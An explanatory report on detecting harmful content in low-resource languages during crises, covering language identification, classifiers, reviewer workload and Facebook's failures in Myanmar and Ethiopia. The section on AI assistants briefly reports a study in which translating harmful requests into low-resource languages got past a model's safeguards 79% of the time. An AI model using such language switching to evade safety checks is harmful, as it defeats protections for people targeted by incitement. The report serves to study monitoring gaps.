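# Safety monitoring in low-resource languages during fast-moving crises

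## How safety monitoring works and why a crisis overloads it

Safety monitoring means finding harmful use of an online service after its release and acting on it. Social networks monitor public posts and comments, and developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do something similar with conversations. Both use a classifier, a program that labels text as harmful or harmless or gives it a score, to sort through far more messages than any staff could read. Reviewers, also called content moderators, then read the messages that the classifier or a user has flagged and decide whether they break the rules.

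This arrangement works best in English and a few other languages with plenty of training text and staff. Wars, pogroms and disasters often happen where people speak other languages. Within days a service may carry calls to attack a neighbourhood, false evacuation orders and fake appeals for donations, in a language that few or none of its reviewers speak. Facebook had this problem in Myanmar in the 2010s and again in Ethiopia from 2020. Most of the published evidence concerns social networks, partly because outsiders can see what people post there.

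### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training software, regardless of how many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two unnamed national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the two main catalogues of language data, while the smaller had 5,500 articles and two entries.

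They then sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, using Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and the two catalogues to measure labelled datasets, in which people have already marked the right answers. Five languages that matter in the history of crisis response all fall in the bottom three classes.

| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Crisis languages and other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
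| 0 | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | **Haitian Creole** |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | **Burmese, Oromo** |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | **Amharic, Tigrinya** |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Ukrainian, Indonesian |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese |
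| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Joshi and colleagues put Amharic in class 2. The other placements come from later work that applies their scheme. *SIB-200* (2023), a topic-classification test in more than 200 languages and dialects, puts Tigrinya in class 2, West Central Oromo in class 1 and Haitian Creole in class 0. It counts classes 0 to 2 as low-resource. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) and *XTREME-UP* (2023) both put Burmese in class 1. *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) gives the same classes as *SIB-200* for Oromo and Haitian Creole.

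The scheme dates from 2020 and is coarse. It counts datasets of every kind, so a class 2 language may have labelled data for translation and none for incitement. A higher class does not guarantee better software either. In *SIB-200*, GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored 67 out of 100 at sorting sentences by topic in Haitian Creole, 37 in Tigrinya and 18 in West Central Oromo. Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French, which probably helped. The kind of text available also matters. For many of the smaller languages, the main source is religious writing such as Bible translations, which contain little of the vocabulary of a riot.

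### From message to action

Suppose someone posts a message in Tigrinya that names a street and urges readers to burn the houses on it. They type it in Latin letters because their phone has no Ethiopic keyboard. Before anyone removes the message, it has to go through language identification, a classifier or a user report, a review queue and a reviewer's decision.

**Language identification.** Software first assigns the message a language, which determines which classifier or settings apply and, later, which reviewers receive the item. This step is nearly solved on clean text but much less accurate on web text, though developers sometimes treat it as solved in general. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common identification programs on 373,230 lines of web text that volunteers had labelled by hand in 109 languages. It used the F1 score, which runs from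 0 to 1 and falls both when a program misses text in a language and when it assigns other text to that language. GlotLID, the program with the widest coverage, scored 0.97 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences but 0.69 on the web text. The best of the eight scored 0.79 on the web text, averaged over only the languages it covers.

Language identification is probably even harder for crisis messages. The team chose its samples using existing identification programs, so the volunteers never saw text that no program recognises. The lines also averaged 215 characters, which is long for a chat message. Using a general-purpose model did not help either. On African languages, GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.67 compared with GlotLID's 0.91, though OpenAI has released stronger models since.

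The Tigrinya message's language is even harder to identify when the message is in Latin letters. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, converted text in five Slavic languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters and gave it to four language identification programs. All four had been almost perfect on the original text. On the converted text, three scored 0 for every language, and the fourth identified only Russian and Bulgarian to any useful degree. Putting spaces between the letters of English words cut three programs' scores to 0 and the other's to 0.12.

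Closely related languages cause a different error. Given short sentences that are correct in both Czech and Slovak, one of the programs answered "Czech" 91% of the time. *ConLID* (2025), which covers about 2,100 languages, also found that most errors assign a text to a high-resource language. Tigrinya and Amharic share a script, and Amharic has more speakers and more data, so Tigrinya messages may be sent to Amharic reviewers. This is an inference, because Tichý and Libovický tested related pairs only among European languages. They also produced the altered spellings by program instead of collecting them from real users.

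Interview evidence suggests that such errors do reach reviewers. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build harm-detection tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, some of them at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. One industry practitioner described Kenyan moderators labelling Swahili dialects they did not understand. The company had tried to match items to people who knew the language, but this often failed because the language identification software was poor.

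A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and almost none exist in a class 0 or class 1 language. Developers can either train the classifier on other languages and hope that what it learns carries over (cross-lingual transfer), or machine-translate each message into a well-resourced language and classify the translation (translate-then-classify).

Neither solves the problem that the software was developed around English. Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into fragments, usually based on how often strings of letters occur together in the training text. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that this method splits words in the wrong places in languages that build long words from many parts, producing meaningless pieces. Tamil researchers described a related failure in tools that reduce words to their roots. The tools reduced a word for nipples,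 common in sexual harassment, to the word for "sprout", and the classifier did not flag it.

A classifier can miss harm or flag harmless speech, and it can make both errors in the same language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace both errors to software that responds to a message's words rather than to what the message does. They compared five open moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages, and the systems did worse in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs.

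**User reports.** People who see a harmful post can report it. This requires no classifier, but it does require buttons and instructions that people can read. For years, most phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese through Zawgyi, a system for encoding letters that is incompatible with Unicode, the international standard, so text written in one appears garbled in the other. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) put the share of phones using Zawgyi above 90%, so most users could not properly read help pages written in Unicode. Facebook's engineers wrote in *Integrating autoconversion* that the split also made automated detection harder and reporting less efficient. User reports are also less reliable in a conflict, because each side can report the other's legitimate posts in bulk.

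**The review queue.** Flagged and reported items wait in a queue, which a service can order by apparent severity, number of viewers or age. The wait depends on how many reviewers can read the language, and there may be very few. One person interviewed by Shahid and colleagues recalled that a social media company had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Companies can hire more reviewers under pressure. Facebook hired 99 native speakers to review content from Myanmar, according to the Devex article *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*.

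A reviewer decides whether the item breaks the rules. Fluency is often not enough, because the harm may lie in a local allusion. Tamil researchers told Shahid and colleagues that in India "shuttlecock" is an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. Reviewers who live abroad can lose touch with such usage. Victoire Rio of the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network told Frontier Myanmar (*On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*) that Facebook's reviewers in Ireland came mostly from the diaspora and had often not lived in Myanmar since the country went online.

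**The action.** The service can then remove the message, limit its spread, warn or suspend the account, or alert someone who can protect the people at risk. A warning won't deter a user who cannot read it, and an appeal against a wrong decision takes up the time of another reviewer who knows the language.

Losses along the way multiply. If identification software labels 70% of a language's messages correctly, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones that reach it, the service flags 56% of the harm before a reviewer has opened anything. (These percentages are invented.)

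### Four measures and the size of the queue

Four quantities describe how well a classifier does its job and how much work it creates:

- Prevalence (p) is the share of all messages that are harmful.
- Recall (r) is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate (f) is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. It follows from the other three: precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

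The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall and the false-positive rate usually move together, because most classifiers output a score and the service flags messages that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. A report that gives only recall or only the false-positive rate can therefore be badly misleading. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if only false positives are counted, since a system that detects nothing in a language also produces no false positives in it.

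The number of reviewers that a service needs each day is

N = V[pr + (1 − p)f] / c

where V is the number of messages a day and c the number of items that one reviewer handles a day. The part in brackets is the share of messages that the classifier flags, harmful and harmless together.

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 2,000,000 messages a day in some language, of which 0.05%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it correctly flags 800 harmful messages and wrongly flags 19,990 of the 1,999,000 harmless ones. The review queue therefore receives 20,790 items a day, of which 3.8% are harmful. A reviewer who checks one item a minute for six hours handles 360 a day, so clearing the queue takes 58 reviewers a day. If each reviewer works five days a week, the service must employ 81 to clear a week's queue.

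If the same service used a weaker classifier, as one might expect in a low-resource language, with a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would find half as much harm and need nearly five times as many staff. In this example, a crisis then triples the message volume and raises the number of harmful messages from 1,000 to 10,000 a day.

| Invented scenario | Harmful messages a day | Flags a day | Harmful messages flagged | Precision | Reviewers needed |
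|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, stronger classifier | 1,000 | 20,790 | 800 | 3.8% | 58 |
| Calm, weaker classifier | 1,000 | 100,350 | 400 | 0.4% | 279 |
| Crisis, stronger classifier | 10,000 | 67,900 | 8,000 | 11.8% | 189 |
| Crisis, weaker classifier | 10,000 | 303,500 | 4,000 | 1.3% | 844 |

Precision rises during a crisis because harm makes up a larger share of the traffic. Reviewers find more harm per minute, but the service still falls further behind.

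Ten reviewers clear 3,600 items a day, so even in calm conditions with the stronger classifier, the queue grows by 17,190 items a day. After a week the backlog is about 120,000 items, and an item joining the end of the queue waits 33 days. If the reviewers pick items at random, they reach about 139 of the day's 1,000 harmful messages, or about 424 of 10,000 in the crisis. Sorting the queue by the classifier's score improves on this to the extent that the score predicts harm in that language.

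Almost all of the load comes from harmless messages flagged by mistake. In a calm period, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the staff needed from 58 to 30, whereas perfect recall would add only 200 flags a day, less than one reviewer's work. The time per item matters just as much. If reviewers handle 180 items a day instead of 360 because they have to work through a machine translation and look up each unfamiliar phrase, the staff needed rises from 58 to 116.

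Because harm is rare in real traffic, published test scores can also overstate how well a classifier will work there. On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, the stronger classifier has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.88. On the invented service's traffic, its recall and false-positive rate are the same, but its F1 score is 0.07.

The formula omits user reports, which add to the queue, and counts only one reading per flagged item. It also treats recall and the false-positive rate as fixed, but both change in a crisis.

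### What a crisis changes besides volume

The words people use to spread hatred change. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that during the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election they were using a popular song, *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"). A classifier trained on the older material would probably miss the song, while a keyword list that includes it would also flag people who just like the music. Recall therefore falls and the false-positive rate rises. Harmless messages about killings, from people who are mourning, warning others or reporting the news, raise the false-positive rate further. If in the crisis above recall fell from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate doubled to 2%, the service would need 350 reviewers instead of 189 and would flag 6,000 harmful messages instead of 8,000.

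Sabadin and colleagues suggest that monitoring would degrade less if it targeted acts such as demanding payment, asking for secrecy or threatening someone. They argue that these acts recur in every language and are therefore a steadier target than words. They present this as a hypothesis, and the test sets that could confirm it for such harms do not yet exist.

The targets also change. A surname, district or trade can become a way to identify the enemy within a day or two, and rules that list protected groups by religion or ethnicity may not cover it. For example, "the people from the lower market" only describes where people are from until somebody starts attacking them, when it can also single them out as targets.

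Rumours are harder to handle than insults because nobody can check them in time. A message may say that soldiers are coming tonight, or that one side has poisoned a well. Removing it may lead to deaths if it is true, but leaving it up may start a massacre if it is false. Rules that only let a reviewer choose between "violates" and "does not violate" are poorly suited to such a message. The reviewer needs a way to slow its spread and somebody local to ask.

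Governments and armies may also cut the internet, which stops users from sending reports and local organisations from explaining them. Traffic in the language drops, which can look like calm on a company's dashboard. The remaining traffic comes largely from the diaspora and from whoever still has a connection, often the authorities. When service returns, days of messages, pictures and accusations can arrive at once.

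Finally, the people who could help are in danger. A reviewer or partner organisation inside the country may face arrest or attack for removing one side's posts, and may have to flee or stop responding just when the queue of posts is longest. Reviewers abroad are safer but may have relatives in the fighting, and some will take sides. Hiring more reviewers quickly means vetting them quickly, and aid agencies and newsrooms are trying to hire the same speakers at the same time.

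### How an AI assistant differs from a social network

People who see a harmful post on a social network can report it, but a conversation with an AI assistant is private. A man who gets an assistant to write a leaflet calling for his neighbours' expulsion has no reason to complain. The neighbours see the leaflet only later, on paper or in a messaging group, with nothing to show where it came from. User reports are the one part of the monitoring chain that needs no language technology, and they hardly exist for this kind of harm. Users may still report harm to themselves, for example when the assistant gives wrong advice about which road is safe.

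Outside organisations can monitor social media, but they cannot monitor assistant conversations unless the developer gives them access. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and collected 612 posts containing hate speech serious enough to call for action. Social networks also order their review queues partly by how many people have seen a post, which indicates how urgent it is. Assistant developers lack this signal, because a text written by an assistant may stay on the user's screen or reach a hundred thousand readers elsewhere, and the developer sees the same conversation either way. Suspending the user's account also does not remove copies that have already been shared elsewhere.

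An assistant has an advantage in timing because it can refuse before any harmful text exists, and a classifier can check both the request and the answer as they pass. But the model's judgement is also weaker in low-resource languages. Sabadin and colleagues review a 2023 study which found that translating harmful English requests into such languages raised the rate at which they got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. They also review a 2024 study which found that even users who were not seeking harmful answers were about three times as likely to get them in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

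Automatic blocking also shifts the burden of false positives from reviewers to users. With the invented figures for the crisis and the stronger classifier, a service that refused every flagged message would turn away 59,900 harmless ones a day, about seven for every harmful one. Some would come from people asking how to dress a wound or whether a bridge was open, and others from journalists and aid workers who wanted a hateful leaflet translated. A classifier that scores only the text cannot recognize the harmless purpose of such a translation request.

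Human review of private conversations raises privacy concerns that review of public posts does not. People tell an assistant things they would never publish, and in a war a record of who asked what, and from where, is dangerous to the person who asked. A developer that recruits reviewers in a hurry must also decide quickly who may read those records.

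## Myanmar, 2013 to 2018: what the case reports show

Millions of Burmese speakers came online within a few years, most of them through Facebook, when there was almost no labelled data in their language. In 2012 only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government opened the telephone market to foreign companies in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and by 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. Phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. These figures come from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), which also describes how Facebook monitored Burmese posts.

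### Warnings, a riot and an army campaign

Violence against Muslims was under way before most people in Myanmar had phones. In 2012, two waves of violence in the western state of Rakhine killed 192 people, by the government's count, and displaced more than 140,000. Most of the displaced were Rohingya, a Muslim minority to whom Myanmar largely denies citizenship.

Activists and researchers began warning Facebook in 2013. Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying online hate speech, met a Facebook vice president that November. He referred her to colleagues, none of whom, she said, could deal with the problem. Matt Schissler, a researcher, described the hate speech and false rumours to staff in several calls in 2014. In 2015 an employee asked him whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes, according to *Deflection*, a timeline by Myanmar activists on Time.Graphics.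 Derek Mitchell, a former US ambassador, told Devex that he never seemed able to get a meeting with anyone from the company.

In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and riots broke out in Mandalay. A Buddhist man and a Muslim man died. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin. According to The Irish Times (2025), Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, claims in a 2025 memoir that the posts stayed up for hours because of delays in reaching him. Meanwhile the government asked Chris Tun, a consultant at Deloitte, to contact Facebook, but he could not get through. The authorities then blocked the site. Myanmar's police chief said they did so to stop incitement and unverified news, according to Global Voices (2014). Facebook later invited officials to report false news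 by email, but Tun found that they had to translate the posts into English first.

On 25 August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 people. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages. Some 700,000 Rohingya fled the country. Online hostility grew within days. Reuters found that more than 1,200 Twitter accounts created between 27 and 31 August had begun following one human rights worker. Analysts read 564 of them and classed 349 as anti-Rohingya. By the end of September, 31% of the new accounts were inactive. A company that starts recruiting reviewers when such a campaign begins will probably not finish until the campaign is over.

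Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company's systems had detected and removed incendiary messages sent that September. Six Myanmar groups that had reported the messages themselves replied: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised. In August 2018 Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate".

### From one reviewer to 99

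| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 1 | No figure | |
| Early 2015 | 2 | 7.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Late 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 202,000 |

The counts up to June 2018 come from Reuters and the activists' timeline. The last count comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a statement by one of Facebook's policy managers. The 2015 user figure covers the whole year, and the June 2018 count leaves out a few Burmese speakers in Dublin. Victoire Rio, the activist who criticised the Dublin team's distance from Myanmar, told Frontier Myanmar that Facebook averaged one reviewer per 115,000 users worldwide. At that rate Myanmar would have had about 174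 reviewers.

Most of these people worked for Accenture, a contractor, on an operation code-named Project Honey Badger. It began in Manila, where the staff who handled posts from Myanmar spoke only English. One of them told Reuters that when they could not understand possible hate speech, they answered "I don't know the language" and left the matter to Facebook. By 2016 the project had moved to Kuala Lumpur, where Accenture expected to recruit Burmese speakers more easily.

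Former reviewers said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, which leaves at most 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. They also said they were trained to leave doubtful posts up. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

These reviewers worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts and did not search for hate speech themselves, so hiring more of them would have shortened the wait without bringing in anything that nobody had reported. People in Myanmar reported little. At first the reporting tool was in English. Activists helped Facebook produce a Burmese version by the end of 2014, but in their timeline they call it "a road to nowhere" because the company had almost nobody to read the reports.

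The reporting tool was also easy to use incorrectly. One post showed a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine under a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. An activist reported it, and Facebook replied that it broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photograph instead of the comment. By then, users had shared the post 229 times.

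Volunteers with contacts inside the company therefore had to find the harm. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) quotes one of them as saying, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us."

### Two encodings for one script

Reading Burmese by machine was hard partly because of Zawgyi, the encoding that most phones in Myanmar used in place of Unicode. A computer stores text as a series of numbers. The two encodings use the same block of numbers for Burmese letters and marks but assign many of them differently, and they store the marks in a different order. This is how each one stores the word "Myanmar" (မြန်မာ):

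| Encoding | Stored codes |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019, 103C, 1014, 103A, 1019, 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B, 1019, 1014, 1039, 1019, 102C |

Both rows look the same on a phone with the matching font, but to a classifier they are different words that match in only three of six positions. Unicode stores the first letter, then the stroke that curls around it. Zawgyi stores the stroke first, because it appears further left, and gives it another number. Unicode uses that number for a different stroke, so Zawgyi text appears garbled on a Unicode phone.

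A list of slurs in Unicode would miss the same slurs in Zawgyi, and a classifier trained on one encoding would have learned little about the other. Zawgyi also lets people type the same word in more than one way, because it has several codes for the same stroke in different widths. Warofka added that Zawgyi left Facebook less able to support Myanmar's other languages.

A developer can deal with most of this by identifying the encoding and converting the text before it reaches the classifier, and Facebook was working on such converters in 2018. The same step would work for an AI assistant. The remaining obstacle is the shortage of labelled examples. Researchers have since addressed it by building a Burmese classifier with native-speaking experts.

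Facebook's translation feature also failed. When Reuters tried it on a post that urged readers to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, that they saw in Myanmar, the English came out as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said that it used a different system to detect hate speech. Had it translated posts into English and then classified them, the classifier would have received a harmless sentence about a rainbow, and an English-speaking reviewer would have had no reason to doubt it. Machine translation has improved greatly since 2018, but a fluent mistranslation still shows no sign of error.

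### Why 63% is not recall

Facebook's main evidence of progress was the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. This share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in that third quarter. It found about 40,000 of them itself, and users or partner groups reported the rest.

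Recall also depends on the harmful posts that nobody noticed, which Facebook's figure leaves out. Facebook's own detection would have caught 40% of the hateful posts that quarter if there were 100,000 of them and 4% if there were a million, but the published share would be 63% in both cases.

The share can also rise without better detection. If users had reported half as much, and Facebook had removed 12,000 items because of their reports instead of 24,000, the share would have risen to 77%. Facebook said the rate of reports in Burmese was low and blamed its reporting tools, font problems and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. An AI assistant receives hardly any such reports, so its share would be close to 100% even with a poor classifier.

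The rise from 13% to 63% probably does reflect better software and more staff finding more hate speech, but Facebook published no count of removals for the earlier quarters, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more. A better measure would be the share of hateful posts the system had caught in a random sample labeled by native speakers. The sample would have to be large, because at the 0.05% prevalence in the previous section's invented example, 20,000 posts would contain only about ten harmful ones.

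### How the inquiries worked

Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments and images that attacked Rohingya or other Muslims and were still on Facebook in early August 2018. Almost all were in Burmese, and some were six years old. Reuters also interviewed more than half a dozen former reviewers. When it showed Facebook some of the posts, the company removed them and said all violated its policies. The collection shows that Facebook missed a lot of this material over a long time. It cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because the team looked for posts that had survived and did not count those that Facebook had removed.

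Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, and BSR kept editorial control. Between May and September 2018, BSR's staff visited the country twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR states that the assessment was not an audit, and it did not judge how well Facebook carried out its policies. Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were broadly adequate but poorly enforced. They asked for reviewers who could see a whole comment thread, and for searches that would catch copied text, since people in Myanmar usually share posts by copying and pasting them.

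BSR assessed Facebook's responsibility using the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company may cause a harm, contribute to it or be linked to it through its products. It judged that Facebook was linked to hate speech and incitement by its users, but that it contributed to violations of free expression when it removed posts by mistake. Contributing is the more serious category, so on this reading a company bears more responsibility for deleting a harmless post than for leaving up a call to murder, although BSR ranked the consequences of leaving up such a call as far more severe.

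News outlets treated the assessment as an admission of guilt. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and attributed the outlets' reading partly to the statement Facebook published with it. In that statement, Warofka agreed that before 2018 the company had not done enough to keep its platform from being used to incite violence.

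The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) has the strongest methods of the case reports but the least information about Facebook. The investigators interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses, checked satellite images and accepted a finding only where a prudent person would have reasonable grounds to believe it. Myanmar refused them entry. They concluded that prosecutors should investigate senior officers for genocide.

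The U.N. investigators gave Facebook one paragraph in their main report. They called it "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described its response as slow and ineffective, though recently improved. In March 2018 their chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The report he signed five months later is more careful. In it, the investigators called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply country-level data on hate speech.

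Amnesty International went further in its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity*, arguing that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to the harm because its algorithms promoted hateful posts, and that Meta owed the Rohingya a remedy. Rohingya refugees had made a similar argument in December 2021, when they sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion.

Meta has accepted that it acted too late and pointed to what it changed. Besides hiring, Facebook began to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and to limit the spread of violent or dehumanising comments until a reviewer could check them. The second measure matters most for a short-staffed service because it reduces the damage done by a long review queue. Meta's later *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* credits BSR's recommendations with shaping the company's investments in moderation.

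### How much violence could better monitoring have prevented?

The case reports are good evidence that Facebook's monitoring failed, and they show where. Independent sources agree on the number of reviewers, and Facebook disputes little of the evidence. Reuters submitted posts that broke existing rules, so in those cases the company had lacked the means to find them.

Facebook did not adopt its policy of removing false news that could lead to violence until July 2018. Even if its one Burmese speaker had been working when the Mandalay rumour spread in 2014, he might have had no clear rule for removing it.

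None of the inquiries measured how much violence the posts caused, and BSR described the relationship as "not fully understood". The effect is uncertain even in Mandalay, where the sequence from rumour to riot is unusually clear. The rumour also spread outside Facebook, and anyone who had copied the text could post it again. Zaw Htay, an official in the president's office, said that blocking the site ended the clashes. But the news report *Myanmar* (2014) described how the authorities also imposed a curfew and sent hundreds of armed police to patrol the city, and either measure could have ended the clashes.

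The 2012 violence gives reason to doubt how much content review could have prevented. It killed far more people than the Mandalay riots, when about one person in a hundred was online. The UN Human Rights Council's investigators found that a Rakhine political party, monks' organisations and officials had spent months preparing it through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. An army under a single command carried out the 2017 campaign, and content reviewers in Kuala Lumpur had no power to reverse its orders.

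The posts may still have made a difference. The investigators also found that hateful rhetoric emboldened perpetrators and made violations seem legitimate, and the army's commander-in-chief used his own Facebook page to justify the operations. Hate speech may have raised public support for the campaign or drawn in civilians who took part.

The case reports also have a selection problem, because investigators went to Myanmar in response to a catastrophe, as they later did to Ethiopia. Nobody has counted the countries where Facebook had equally few reviewers and no massacre followed. To estimate the effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as districts that got mobile coverage in different years, and data on what people in each district saw, much of which Facebook held.

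The case for hiring reviewers does not depend on such an estimate. Reuters reported that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month. At $1,000 a month, 174 reviewers, the number implied by Facebook's global average, would have earned about $2.1 million a year in total, excluding the contractor's fees and overheads. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion.

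## Ethiopia since 2020: what the case reports show

When war broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020, Facebook had ranked the country among those most at risk of violence for about a year. Unlike in Myanmar, where it had ignored or missed warnings, the company had identified the risk itself. The case reports describe what it did during that year.

The war began on 4 November 2020, when Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed sent troops against the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. He said that forces in the region had attacked army bases. Fighting spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions and lasted until an agreement on 2 November 2022. According to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), up to 600,000 civilians may have died. The government cut Tigray's phone and internet connections a day after the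 war began. The shutdown lasted nearly two years, so people in the region could not see or report what others were posting about them.

### Two riots and a letter

Facebook posts had preceded mass violence in Ethiopia twice in the previous thirteen months. In October 2019 Jawar Mohammed, an Oromo opposition politician, posted that the government wanted to withdraw his police guards and that his life was in danger. Protests began immediately, and security forces and mobs killed 86 people in two days. Jawar then posted an appeal for calm, and the violence soon stopped. In June 2020 three people killed Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer. Calls for revenge on the Amhara, another large ethnic group, spread on Facebook, and at least 177 people died in the mob violence and police crackdown that followed. According to Amnesty International, Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo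 for the first time soon afterwards.

In July 2020, activists and human rights groups asked Facebook to stop promoting posts that incited violence, temporarily restrict sharing and assess its effect on human rights in Ethiopia (Access Now, *Open letter to Facebook on violence-inciting speech*, 2020). Facebook's director of human rights policy replied eleven weeks later, 23 days before the war in Tigray began. She wrote that Ethiopia had been in the "highest priority tier" for almost a year and that Facebook had made significant engineering and linguistic investments there, but she didn't name any languages (Sissons, *Ethiopia Response*, 2020).

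### Which languages Facebook could handle

Much of what outsiders know about those investments comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave the US Congress thousands of internal documents in 2021, which journalists called the Facebook Papers. One document showed that Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo in 2020, according to a Reuters story on TechCentral. Amnesty International, citing press reports on other documents, says that the software for removing posts could not read the local script and that language barriers stopped Ethiopians from reporting posts. In 2021 staff rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and the company's capacity to respond as zero out of three.

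Accounts of the next stage disagree. Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook's safety systems covered two of the six languages used in Ethiopia, according to allAfrica's *Facebook's Lack of Content Control Stokes Violence in Ethiopia*. Council on Foreign Relations writers say that Facebook still had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Ethiopia in late 2021. Yet Facebook (2021) said in a post before the June 2021 election that it was already detecting hate speech automatically in Amharic and Oromo.

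Facebook's version is better supported on hate speech, because in July 2021 its Amharic classifier flagged a post that later went to the Oversight Board, a panel Facebook set up to rule on disputed decisions. The claim about late 2021 probably mistakes the date of the leak for the date of the documents. The claim may still be right about misinformation, since Facebook described no Ethiopian classifier for that and relied on fact-checkers and a list of dangerous claims drawn up with local partners.

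A classifier may also exist but work badly. International Crisis Group, citing the leaked documents, reports that Facebook's algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo.

| Language | Human review | Automated detection of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | More native speakers hired by June 2021 | None in 2020, running by June 2021 |
| Oromo | More native speakers hired by June 2021 | None in 2020, running by June 2021 |
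| Somali | More native speakers hired by June 2021 | Not on Meta's list in November 2021 |
| Tigrinya | "Capacity to review" by June 2021 | Not on Meta's list in November 2021 |
| About 80 others | None | None |

The entries for 2021 come from that June post and from a November post by two managers at Meta, formerly Facebook. In *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, Ndegwa and Smith (2021) called these efforts "industry-leading".

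Tigrinya, the main language of the region at war, had the weakest support. This did less harm to Tigrayans' safety than it might have, because much of the abuse against them was in Amharic. But it made enforcement uneven, since software could find some incitement in Amharic, while incitement in Tigrinya stayed up until somebody reported it. A company that polices one side's language more closely than the other's will struggle to look neutral in a civil war.

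Haugen also said, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that the classifiers came late because Facebook added languages "usually under crisis conditions" and could take up to a year to build even a minimal system. Facebook's timeline is consistent with her account. It put Amharic and Oromo on a list of priorities for automated detection in the first half of 2021 and, seven months after the war began, announced that the classifiers were running. If Facebook had started building them when it moved Ethiopia into the top tier, a year's work would have finished at about the time the war broke out.

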